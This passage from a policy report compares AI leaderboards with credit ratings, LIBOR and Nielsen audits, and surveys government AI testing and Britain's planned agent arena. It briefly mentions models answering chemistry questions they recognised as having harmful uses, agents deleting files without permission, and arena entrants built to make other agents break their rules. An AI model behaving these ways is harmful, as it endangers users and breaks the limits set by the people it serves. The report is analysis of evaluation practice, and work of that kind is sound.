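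Eight months later, none of the 1,108 results across 44 official leaderboards had a badge, according to *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026). VIDRAFT, the start-up with the drug leaderboard, made the count and dated it 22 October. VIDRAFT had an interest in how people read these tables, because its own entries were first on 11 of the 44. But those entries were unverified too, so the count doesn't make the company look better, and anyone can repeat it through Hugging Face's public interface.

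To earn a badge, someone has to run the test on Hugging Face's own computing service with a particular program, which then issues a cryptographic proof. The count shows that nobody with a result on these leaderboards had done this successfully, but the unverified scores may still be correct and honest. Even a badge wouldn't show that a model hadn't trained on the questions.

Without badges, readers must rely on what labs choose to disclose. Blanco reports that 16 of the 33 first-place results from organisations other than VIDRAFT had no notes on how they were measured. The method can change a score. On AIME 2026, a mathematics test, VIDRAFT's entry has a score of 100 because it counts the most common of 16 answers to each question, but its average accuracy was 98.75. On the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, VIDRAFT led by 0.12 points, well under the standard error of about 0.42.

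Labs have little reason to earn a badge while an unverified score can take first place. Hugging Face could change this by ranking verified results separately or above the rest.

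## How private ratings and benchmarks in finance came under public rules

Financial markets also came to depend on measures produced by private organizations that wrote their own rules. Governments intervened after credit ratings misled investors in the run-up to the 2008 crisis and banks manipulated LIBOR, an interest rate used in contracts around the world. The US television industry instead set up a council to audit its audience figures.

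### Ratings that investors had to use

A credit rating is an opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, usually given on a scale whose top grade is AAA. John Moody published the first bond ratings in a book in April 1909. No law mentioned them, but *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that they changed bond yields, the returns investors demanded. Arena is at a similar stage, since people consult it although no law tells them to.

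American regulators later made ratings hard to avoid, even for investors who thought them worthless. In 1936 they barred banks from investing in bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, began to recognise particular agencies whose ratings counted under its rules.

At about the same time, rating agencies that had sold subscriptions to investors began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's did so in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974. A common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share one subscription.

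### Did issuer-pays raise ratings?

Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did, which let researchers measure how the change affected ratings. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, because it would have raised both agencies' ratings.

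S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a whole category. The increase lowered a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

However, the higher ratings may also have been more accurate. Bonsall (2014) studied the same switches in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* and found that issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default than investor-paid ones. Bonsall attributes this to companies sharing more private information with an agency when they have a contract with it. If so, S&P may have been too pessimistic before 1974. Both studies show that S&P's ratings rose when issuers began to pay, but they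 differ on how much of the rise was error.

Charging investors doesn't remove the conflict of interest either. An investor who already owns a bond wants it rated well, and an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that such preferences are likely to bias investor-paid ratings. A company with products built on one AI model could put similar pressure on a buyer-funded leaderboard. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop around for the highest rating, but argues that stopping them wouldn't be enough to make ratings accurate.

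### The failure of 2008 and the new rules

Rating shopping did the most damage in mortgage securities, which banks create by pooling home loans and selling claims on the repayments. If one agency wouldn't rate a security AAA, the bank went to another that would (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). In 2006 Moody's gave AAA ratings to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, according to the 2011 report of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Of the mortgage securities it rated AAA that year, 83% later lost that rating. Moody's employees testified that the company encouraged them to focus on revenue and market share after it went public.

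Issuer-pays was one problem. The agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide. Banks could run these models themselves and adjust a pool of loans until it just qualified for AAA, much as an AI lab can tune a model for a known test.

In 2006, Congress required credit rating agencies to register with the SEC and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added yearly inspections and told regulators to remove references to ratings from their own rules. In the EU, a 2009 regulation required agencies to register, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has supervised them since 2011.

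Both jurisdictions also went beyond disclosure and banned some conflicts outright. Several of these have close counterparts among leaderboard operators:

| Ban on rating agencies | Comparable tie in AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| US: rating a client that provided 10% or more of the agency's revenue in the past year | A lab that buys a large share of an operator's evaluations |
| US: rating a security after advising the issuer on how to structure it | A company that sells a lab training data and then ranks its models |
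| EU: rating a company when one investor owns at least 10% of both the company and the agency | A venture firm that owns part of an operator and part of a lab |

A customer that provided a fifth of Arena's revenue would be well over the American limit. The European rule would be less restrictive, since a venture firm could own 10% of Arena and 1% of a lab without breaking it.

The evidence that regulation improved ratings is weak, and issuers still pay for most of them. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that after the law, agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings, issued more false warnings about companies that didn't default, and made less informative downgrades. The agencies seem to have become more anxious to avoid blame without becoming more accurate. But the study covers only corporate bonds, so it can't show whether the rules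 improved the rating of mortgage securities, where the worst failures occurred.

### How a bank could move LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was supposed to measure what banks paid to borrow from one another for short periods. It set the payments on loans, mortgages and derivatives worth at least $300 trillion. Yet it came from a daily survey in which a panel of banks estimated what they would have to pay to borrow. Each working day the British Bankers' Association, their trade body, published an average of the answers, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters.

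Leaving out extreme answers didn't stop manipulation. Suppose 16 banks submit 3.01%, 3.02% and so on up to 3.16%. The middle eight answers run from 3.05% to 3.12%, and LIBOR is their average, 3.085%. If the bank that submitted 3.12% submits 3.00% instead, the calculation discards its false answer, but the middle eight now run from 3.04% to 3.11% and LIBOR falls to 3.075%. On a $10 billion contract, that hundredth of a percentage point is worth $250,000 over three months.

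Traders at several banks asked the colleagues who submitted the estimates to raise or lower them so that the traders' bets would pay off. During the financial crisis, some banks also gave low estimates to avoid looking weak. In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay about £290 million to British and American authorities, and other banks later paid larger penalties.

### From global principles to a narrower EU law

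In July 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of financial regulators, published 19 principles for financial benchmarks. In finance, a benchmark is a published rate or index that contracts refer to, and its administrator is the organisation responsible for producing it. Under the principles, the administrator should manage conflicts of interest, publish its method and explain any important change in advance. It should also have a complaints procedure, arrange audits and keep records that let an auditor reconstruct the figure. Arena publishes its method, but it has announced some important changes only after making them and has no formal appeals process.

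IOSCO also wanted benchmarks to rest on real transactions where possible. LIBOR couldn't meet this standard even with better supervision, because banks had largely stopped making the unsecured loans it was meant to measure. Regulators therefore moved contracts to rates calculated from actual loans, such as SOFR in the United States, and the last LIBOR panel closed in 2023.

The EU made many of IOSCO's principles binding in its 2016 Benchmarks Regulation. LexisNexis' *EU Benchmarks Regulation (BMR)* presents the law as a response to the LIBOR scandal and similar ones. It covered any index that determined payments on a financial contract or measured the performance of an investment fund. According to Clifford Chance's *EU cuts scope of Benchmarks Regulations* (2025), all EU benchmark administrators needed authorisation or registration, with stricter duties for the most important benchmarks.

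The European Union later narrowed its rules. *Regulation (EU) 2025/914* (2025), which made the change, says in its preamble that the old rules had put a disproportionate burden on administrators of smaller benchmarks. Since January 2026 the rules have covered only critical and significant benchmarks, along with certain climate and commodity benchmarks, according to ESMA's *Benchmark Administrators*. Administrators outside the new scope were due to leave ESMA's register on 1 October 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA statement on transitional provisions under the BMR review* (2026). The UK Treasury has consulted on regulating only benchmarks or administrators that could threaten the whole financial system.

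A benchmark is significant if the financial contracts and funds that refer to it are worth at least €50 billion on average over six months. A national regulator can also designate a smaller one as significant if it has "no, or very few, appropriate market-led substitutes" and its failure would seriously harm markets, consumers or the wider economy. These conditions resemble the three tests for infrastructure, which cover reliance on a service, substitutes for it, and harm to people who never chose to use it.

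Prediction markets also use Arena's table to decide payouts, but the Polymarket bet on Anthropic drew only about $2 million. Even if EU law treated such bets as financial contracts, the threshold for regulation would be tens of thousands of times higher than that. Arena would probably not meet the alternative test either, because buyers can get similar information elsewhere.

### The council that audits Nielsen

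Broadcasters and advertisers use audience ratings, mostly from Nielsen, to agree on the price of television advertising. In 1963 and 1964 a committee of the US House of Representatives held hearings on the ratings' accuracy. It concluded that self-regulation with independent audits was better than government intervention, according to the Media Rating Council's *History of MRC*. The industry then set up and funded the body that became the council.

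The Media Rating Council sets minimum standards and accredits services that meet them. Accounting firms audit the services, which pay for the audits. The Independent Task Force on Television Measurement's *Select Committee Report* (2005) explains that the services aren't members of the council, and that they take part voluntarily and provide their information in confidence.

The council can withdraw accreditation, and in September 2021 it suspended Nielsen's national accreditation after the company undercounted viewers during the pandemic. A trade group estimated that one part of the error, the undercount of viewing in places like bars and restaurants, cost $700 million in revenue (Fortune, 2022). Nielsen said the suspension would "not impact the usability of our data", according to AdExchanger's *MRC strips Nielsen of its national, local TV accreditation*. But Marketing Dive reports that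 several rivals became stronger competitors before Nielsen regained accreditation in 2023, so the suspension may have hurt its business.

An accredited service can still have serious faults. In January 2025 the council accredited a new Nielsen service that combines a panel of households with data from set-top boxes and smart televisions. By September the council was demanding changes. TV Technology's *MRC Raises Concerns About Nielsen National Big Data + Panel Television Service* lists some of the council's concerns, including a fall of more than 10% in the measured audience aged 25 to 54 and problems with the panel's representativeness.

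Nielsen then postponed two of the required changes until August 2026, after the "upfront" season, when advertisers buy much of their airtime in advance. The Current's *Nielsen delays MRC-required fixes to TV currency beyond upfronts* puts spending in the 2025 season at roughly $18 billion. The service was still accredited in May 2026, when the Media Rating Council issued an update. Advertisers therefore bought airtime using an accredited measure with known faults, although changing the method during negotiations would have caused problems too.

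The council can't force Nielsen to do anything. A senator explained at a U.S. Senate hearing that a 2005 bill would require Nielsen to accept the council's changes if the company fell below minimum standards of accuracy. Congress didn't pass the bill.

### Where the comparisons hold

Several writers on AI evaluation have drawn lessons from the rating agencies. Kalkar and colleagues warn against letting labs choose and pay the organisations that verify their systems, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar point about auditors. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), Dave, Truong and colleagues apply the comparison to leaderboards, citing Scale AI's rankings and Meta's 27 private variants on Arena. The comparison with LIBOR appears to be new. The one with the Media Rating Council extends Sacra's description of Arena as the Nielsen of AI.

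| | Credit ratings | LIBOR | US television ratings | Arena's voting leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Mostly the issuers | Users, through licence fees | Broadcasters and advertisers | Labs and other companies that buy evaluations; investors |
| Who supplies the data? | Issuers, plus public sources | Banks with a stake in the result | Households and their devices | Users, who vote on answers from labs' models |
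| Does the law require its use? | It did in many cases; US regulators have since removed many requirements | Generally no, but existing contracts did | No | No |
| Can the thing measured adapt? | Yes, especially mortgage securities | Banks could change their estimates | Yes, broadcasters can change programmes | Yes, labs can train for votes |
| Is the truth later revealed? | Yes, when borrowers repay or default | Partly, through actual loans | Rarely | No single event reveals it |

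The evidence on issuer-pays ratings suggests that any bias at Arena might be small and concentrated on the customers with the most money or prestige at stake. The same research design might also work for leaderboards. A researcher could check whether labs rose on Arena, relative to their places on other leaderboards, after they began paying for evaluations. The researcher would need a list of customers and the dates they began paying.

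Rating shopping is only partly possible with AI leaderboards. An issuer could decline to hire a strict agency, whereas Arena promises to rank public models whether or not their labs pay. But a lab can advertise whichever leaderboard ranks it highest. It can also do something similar within a single leaderboard by testing variants privately and withdrawing the ones that score badly.

Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, studied a conflict closer to the one covered by the SEC's ban on advising issuers. They worried that a company that sells training data and runs a leaderboard would favour models trained on its own data, even if everyone acted in good faith. To test this, they trained one copy of a small model on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then had both larger models judge the copies. The copy trained on GPT-4o's answers led by 7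 rating points when GPT-4o judged, and the copy trained on Claude's answers led by 81 when Claude judged. AI models stood in for human experts, so the effect among people could be smaller. A rule against dishonesty wouldn't prevent this bias, but having different people write training data and judge models might reduce it.

LIBOR is a better match for scores that labs report themselves, such as the unverified results on Hugging Face, than for Arena, where a lab can't simply submit the score it would like. With both LIBOR and self-reported scores, an interested party supplies the number, and outsiders often can't see what it is based on. Applied to AI, IOSCO's preference for real transactions would mean preferring tests run by someone other than the lab.

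No law requires buyers to use Arena's rankings, so those who distrust them can ignore them. This is an important difference from credit ratings before 2008, when American rules kept banks from ignoring Moody's. The risk would grow if a government required a minimum rank for public contracts, since buyers would have to follow the ranking even after they stopped trusting it.

Full disclosure of methods is riskier for AI benchmarks than for most financial ones. Publishing how a share index works doesn't change what the shares are worth, but publishing a test's questions lets labs train on them. Ratings of mortgage securities are a closer parallel, because banks designed the securities around the rating agencies' models. Letting an auditor see the questions in confidence, as the Media Rating Council's auditors see Nielsen's data, reduces this risk.

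Regulators can also check credit ratings against later defaults. The SEC makes agencies publish how often borrowers with each rating defaulted, so readers can see whether AAA bonds were safer. No comparable event shows whether a model deserved a score of 1,527 on Arena. A leaderboard operator could test narrower predictions, such as how often an agent will delete files without permission, against what happens in use, if the companies using the agent report their incidents.

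## What governments and standards bodies measure today

Public bodies have written a good deal of guidance on how to test AI models, and they test some models themselves, but they seldom publish comparisons that would help someone choose a model. Most of their published results concern dangers such as help with cyberattacks, and no public body keeps a general ranking as current as Arena's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, contrasts governments' treatment of AI with the work of the US car safety agency, which writes safety standards, crash-tests cars and publishes the results.

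### Standards and guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, wants to create an international standard for AI testing and describes its plan in *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025). A zero draft is a preliminary text that a standards committee can use as a starting point. NIST would give its draft to INCITS/AI, which represents the United States in SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. If SC 42 took up the proposal, its members would negotiate the final text, and NIST would have no more influence than any other contributor.

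NIST accepted comments on an outline until 12 September 2025, and the later steps were still to come. An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, so a standard that named particular tests could be out of date before it was published. Partly for this reason, NIST kept the outline general, with no required benchmarks or pass marks. An evaluator would decide what a test is for, choose a method that suits that purpose, and explain how uncertain the result is.

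NIST's definitions of testing and validation are still useful for reading leaderboards. Testing means measuring specified characteristics by a repeatable procedure, such as counting how many questions a model answers correctly. Validation means establishing that a system meets a particular user's needs, which requires knowing who the user is. A leaderboard can therefore test a model, but the City of Amsterdam would have to validate it for its own work.

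NIST also writes more practical guidance, such as its draft AI 800-2 on automated benchmarks for language models. On 24 November 2026 it asked for comments on another draft, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI, and "uplift" is the help a model gives someone beyond what they could already do.

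Nine countries and the European Union cooperate on similar advice through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance, *Best Practice*, for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests.

Under this guidance, evaluators should define what they want to measure before they start, look at the questions themselves, run each question several times and keep full records. They should also record which company hosted the model. When Stenstrom and colleagues changed the host for their office tasks, one model's score more than doubled.

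Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to get the best performance from a model. The Network's most demanding advice is to make these adjustments on one set of questions and report the score on another. It calls ignoring this rule "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and 20–30% for the final score.

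Setting questions aside for adjustments makes the final score less precise. On a 500-question test, an evaluator would have only 100 to 150 questions left for the final score. If a model answered half of them correctly, the margin of error would be 8 to 10 percentage points, compared with about 4 if all 500 counted. The Network says the percentages are only a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a very large test could set aside a smaller share for adjustments.

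The same principle applies to private testing on Arena, where fresh votes after a model's release do the job of the separate questions.

The guidance leaves out several subjects that matter to leaderboards, including how to interpret results and how to build a new test. It also leaves most of the special problems of testing agents to other documents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members will turn to agents next.

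Canada's contribution, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends that evaluators report their results with the exact version of the model, the margin of error and, as under AEF-1, their relationship with the developer. The post also recommends keeping a large share of test questions secret, and suggests that the Network's members are well placed to hold them.

None of these documents is binding by itself, so Arena could ignore all of them without breaking a law. A buyer could make one binding by writing it into a contract, and a legislature could do so by referring to it in a law.

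### How the American and British institutes test models

NIST's AI testing unit was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). All the test reports discussed here carry the older name. According to ABC News, the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI has said it employs more than 100 technical staff. At its June 2026 rate, Arena's revenue would equal the center's annual budget in a little over five weeks.

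Both institutes can test an open-weight model without its developer's help. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers. It reached the American models through cloud services. For the tests of ability, it used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the outer safeguards that block dangerous requests. The institutes depend on labs' voluntary cooperation for this kind of access.

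Switching the safeguards off makes sense for measuring how much damage someone could do by misusing a model. It is less helpful to a buyer, because the public can't use that version. CAISI kept the safeguards on when it tested whether the models would refuse harmful requests.

For the mathematics tests, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a prompt supplied by its developer, Z.ai. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. This choice seems fair because the aim was to find out what the model could do, but a customer who didn't know the prompt would get worse results.

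In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint test of another Chinese model a week after its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average.

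UK AISI and CAISI acknowledged that the simulated network in their joint test had no defenders and that Kimi K3's overall cyber score rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on that benchmark in the joint report, while CAISI had reported 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9, two weeks earlier. The difference is small, but it shows that official scores also vary between runs.

### A named comparison: DeepSeek V4

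CAISI (2026) concluded in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months.

CAISI's method resembles Arena's, except that models compete against tasks instead of each other. The calculation gives each model an ability score R and each task a difficulty D on the same scale, so that

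P(model solves task) = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − R)/400))

DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task with a difficulty of 800, DeepSeek V4 would succeed half the time, Opus 4.6 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 93% of the time. The margins of error were 27 or 28 points, so these gaps are too large to be due to chance.

CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, and equal weight to each test within a field. For the nine tests it used on DeepSeek V4, this works out as follows:

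| Test | Weight | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: CTF-Archive-Diamond | 20% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Abstract reasoning: ARC-AGI-2 | 20% | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Software: PortBench | 10% | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Software: SWE-bench Verified | 10% | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Science: FrontierScience | 10% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science: GPQA-Diamond | 10% | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Mathematics: three tests | 20% in total | 96–97% | 92–95% | 96–100% |

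DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 or came within 5 points of it on six of the nine tests. It was 14 to 17 points behind on the other three, which make up half the weight. With equal weighting, those three would have counted for a third, and the overall gap would probably have been smaller.

CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick tests that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Two of the three tests on which DeepSeek V4 did badly, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, use questions that aren't public. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it secret, and the ARC-AGI-2 questions had reached only a few outside parties. DeepSeek may therefore have overfitted to the public tests. But PortBench requires a model to rewrite whole programs in another language, while SWE-bench Verified requires it to fix bugs,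 so DeepSeek V4 may simply be worse at rewriting programs.

Some of the public tests were also weak evidence. All three models scored above 90% in mathematics, which left little room to tell them apart. OpenAI had already abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February.

Outsiders can rerun the public tests but not PortBench. CAISI, a government agency, published its formula and weights and promised a fuller description of PortBench later. For now, readers have to trust the agency's PortBench results, and PortBench was one of the tests that most separated the Chinese model from its American rivals.

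CAISI's choice of models to write about makes that trust harder to give. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covered earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, and CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking that November. Together with the reports on DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, CAISI has published five evaluations of Chinese models, with American models as the reference points. The reason is partly innocent, because CAISI can download Chinese open-weight models without asking anyone. CAISI and its British counterpart, both then under earlier names, also published joint tests of two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, in late 2024.

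### What stays secret

American testing became more secretive in the summer of 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports still came out in July. By November, ABC News reported that the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head.

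Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear the administration could alter or mute findings to please the industry, though the AP article doesn't identify any finding that the White House changed. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention.

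An executive order signed in June set up a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Labs take part voluntarily, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). If a model meets a secret threshold, the government asks its lab for up to 30 days' access before the lab releases it to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The federation objects that nobody outside would catch a mistake, and proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments.

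The testing framework that followed is secret too. The White House finalised it in August but hadn't released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the process could influence how labs develop advanced AI, though many of its details are confidential.

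There are good reasons to hide questions about weapons or hacking, and a secret test is harder to train for. Hiding which models were tested and how they scored is harder to justify, because publishing a model's poor score on a chemistry test doesn't reveal the test's contents.

CAISI sometimes develops tests with outside companies. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the center under a research agreement. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI tested about 30 models, which got roughly half the questions right on average, while the best got about 67%. Even when models recognised that a question could have a harmful use, they usually answered it.

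Scale AI's head of policy told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely used ones. But in this case Scale AI, which has Meta as a large shareholder, helped create the government's test and ran it on the models. Working with the government gives Scale AI's tests more authority but doesn't remove that conflict of interest.

### Benchmarks in EU law

The EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a legal role but doesn't name any. Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must state these systems' accuracy, and the measures they used, in the instructions for use. The article also requires the European Commission to work with measurement and benchmarking authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks, but doesn't require it to run any.

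Annex XIII concerns general-purpose models, the kind that Arena ranks. It lists what the Commission should consider when deciding whether such a model poses a "systemic risk", a finding that brings extra duties on testing and security. The criteria include benchmark results, the model's size, the computing power used to train it and the number of business users. A lab that wants a high score on a leaderboard might therefore prefer a lower one on a test that could bring stricter regulation.

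The Act also lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model and demand access to it, including to the source code, if a lab's documents aren't enough to show whether it is complying. The American and British institutes have no such power. A lab that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Labs can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code requires evaluators testing for systemic risk to show that a test measures what it should, that its results carry over to real use, and that others can reproduce them. For labs that sign the code, these requirements are closer to binding rules than anything in the Network's own guidance.

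The AI Office has bought much of its testing capacity from outside. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for help in assessing risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. The office then had more than 125 staff, but these included lawyers, economists and administrators. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has studied how to classify models by their abilities, and its researchers reviewed about 100 studies of the weaknesses of AI benchmarks. This work helps officials interpret scores, but it doesn't give buyers a table comparing models.

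### NIST's ranking of face recognition software

NIST does publish a full ranking of another kind of AI, face recognition software. It has run public comparisons of this software since 2000, and developers have been able to enter at any time since 2017. The programme is now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation.

Developers from any country can enter NIST's test for free. They send NIST a compiled program, so they don't have to reveal its source code. NIST runs the program on its own computers, using photographs from sources such as visa applications, border crossings and police files. The developers never receive these photographs, so they can't train on them.

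In the simplest test, the program compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. It can make two kinds of mistake, accepting a stranger or rejecting the right person. A program can always reduce one by making more of the other, so NIST fixes the rate of accepting strangers and ranks programs by how often they reject the right person. For example, it may set every program to accept no more than one stranger in a million. If program A then rejects 0.2% of genuine matches and program B rejects 0.5%, an airport would wrongly turn away 20 of every 10,000 travellers with A and 50 with B.

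A buyer can interpret these figures, unlike a score of 1,527 on Arena. They can be calculated because each pair of photographs has a correct answer, whereas the task of writing a letter of resignation does not.

NIST lets a developer enter a new program for this test only once every four months, so a company can't submit 27 variants at once and keep the luckiest. It can still enter a prototype that differs from the product it sells, much as Meta entered an experimental version of Maverick.

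In 2019 NIST also used the entries to study whether face recognition errors vary by demographic group, which buyers would struggle to test themselves. It ran 189 programs on more than 18 million photographs of about 8.5 million people. Many programs were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two strangers from some groups than from others, though the most accurate ones showed much smaller differences.

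CAISI can copy most of this design for open-weight models, which it already runs on its own servers. Closed models are harder to test this way because an evaluator usually has to send its secret questions to the lab's servers. To keep them secret, CAISI would need either the model's weights, which are the lab's most valuable files, or a secure place to run the model that both sides trust.

### State-backed rankings of language models

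A few public bodies in Europe and Asia rank language models, mostly for languages that the big American leaderboards cover less well. The French culture ministry and the state's digital agency opened compar:IA in October 2024. Users vote on pairs of anonymous answers, as on Arena. The project releases its conversations and votes for others to use, and shows users an estimate of the energy each answer used.

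A model from the French company Mistral came first in the ranking compar:IA published in November 2025. Most of the voters write in French and may prefer how Mistral's model writes it, so the result isn't evidence of favouritism. Doubters can check the ranking against the open data, which they couldn't do if it were based on an official panel's opinion.

South Korea's National Information Society Agency ran the Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard with Upstage, a Korean AI company, and kept its test questions private. AI Singapore, a national research programme, maintains SEA-HELM, which scores models in Southeast Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Tamil. Upstage and AI Singapore also develop language models, so each of these publicly backed rankings has been run at least partly by an organisation that competes in it.

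Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that Chinese authorities had begun work on a state-led AI safety benchmark that would address problems such as data leaks and false answers. The benchmark could support a public ranking, but the government could equally keep the scores for its regulators.

### Britain's plan for a public arena

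Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) wants to pay a contractor to build and run a public arena for AI agents. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), published in March, sets aside about £10 million over three years. The money comes from a £49.8 million programme on how agents can deal safely with other agents they have no reason to trust.

Agents in this arena would interact with each other instead of competing for a voter's approval. For example, one agent might have to arrange a meeting without revealing why its owner is free on Tuesday, while another tries to find out. The first agent would get one score for arranging the meeting and another for keeping the secret. ARIA wants both scores because an agent that refuses to talk to anyone is perfectly secure but useless. Some entrants would act only as attackers, trying to make other agents break their rules.

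ARIA planned an arena that anyone in the world could enter. It would have a live leaderboard, a snapshot of the results every three months, £250,000 in prizes each quarter and a £1 million grand prize each season. ARIA would choose the challenges and govern the programme, while a contractor would build and run the software and maintain the leaderboard. The arena was scheduled to open fully in October 2026.

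ARIA plans to be much more open than Arena. The software would be open source by default, and anyone could eventually download the results and transcripts of the agents' messages to each other. Researchers could then recalculate the scores and look for scoring mistakes.

The arrangement would leave some familiar problems in place. ARIA would consider an AI lab as the contractor, so a lab could run a leaderboard on which its own agents compete. ARIA may also base part of the contractor's pay on how many people use the arena, which would reward popular challenges whether or not they measured security well. It does not promise fairness between entrants with different computing budgets, so a well-funded team might win by spending more on each task, although ARIA may reward cheaper agents in some challenges.

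## Whether public bodies should regulate leaderboards or run them

Governments could leave private leaderboards alone, set rules for them, pay for independent ones or run their own. The case for public action depends on four claims: rankings affect matters important to the public, competition won't correct their distortions, public bodies could rank models better or supervise operators competently, and the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

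### Do rankings matter enough?

A survey in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited by Kalkar and colleagues, found that 91% of North American respondents worked for organisations that used AI in at least one business function. Few of these organisations can see how a lab built or tested its model. If many of them consult the same ranking, they could all make the same mistake.

People can use AI without relying on a leaderboard, and there is still no good evidence that wrong rankings have seriously harmed people who never chose to consult them.

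Such harm would be hard to detect, since a city that bought the second-best chatbot might never find out. That is mainly a reason to collect better evidence, and a survey of how organisations buy AI would cost much less than a regulator. For now, this premise supports only modest measures.

### Would competition fix the distortions?

Arena has rivals, including Scale AI's voting leaderboard, SEAL Showdown. It has voters in more than 100 countries and ranks models by region, profession and age group, according to OODA Loop's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*. Critics have also influenced Arena, which changed its rules on private testing after Singh and colleagues' study.

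But readers pay nothing, so operators compete mostly for the labs' money. A second voting site with the same customers would have the same reason as Arena to let labs hide their weak variants. Competition will probably give buyers more rankings to choose from, but it is unlikely to end practices that suit every large lab. This premise is stronger than the first.

### Could a public body do it well?

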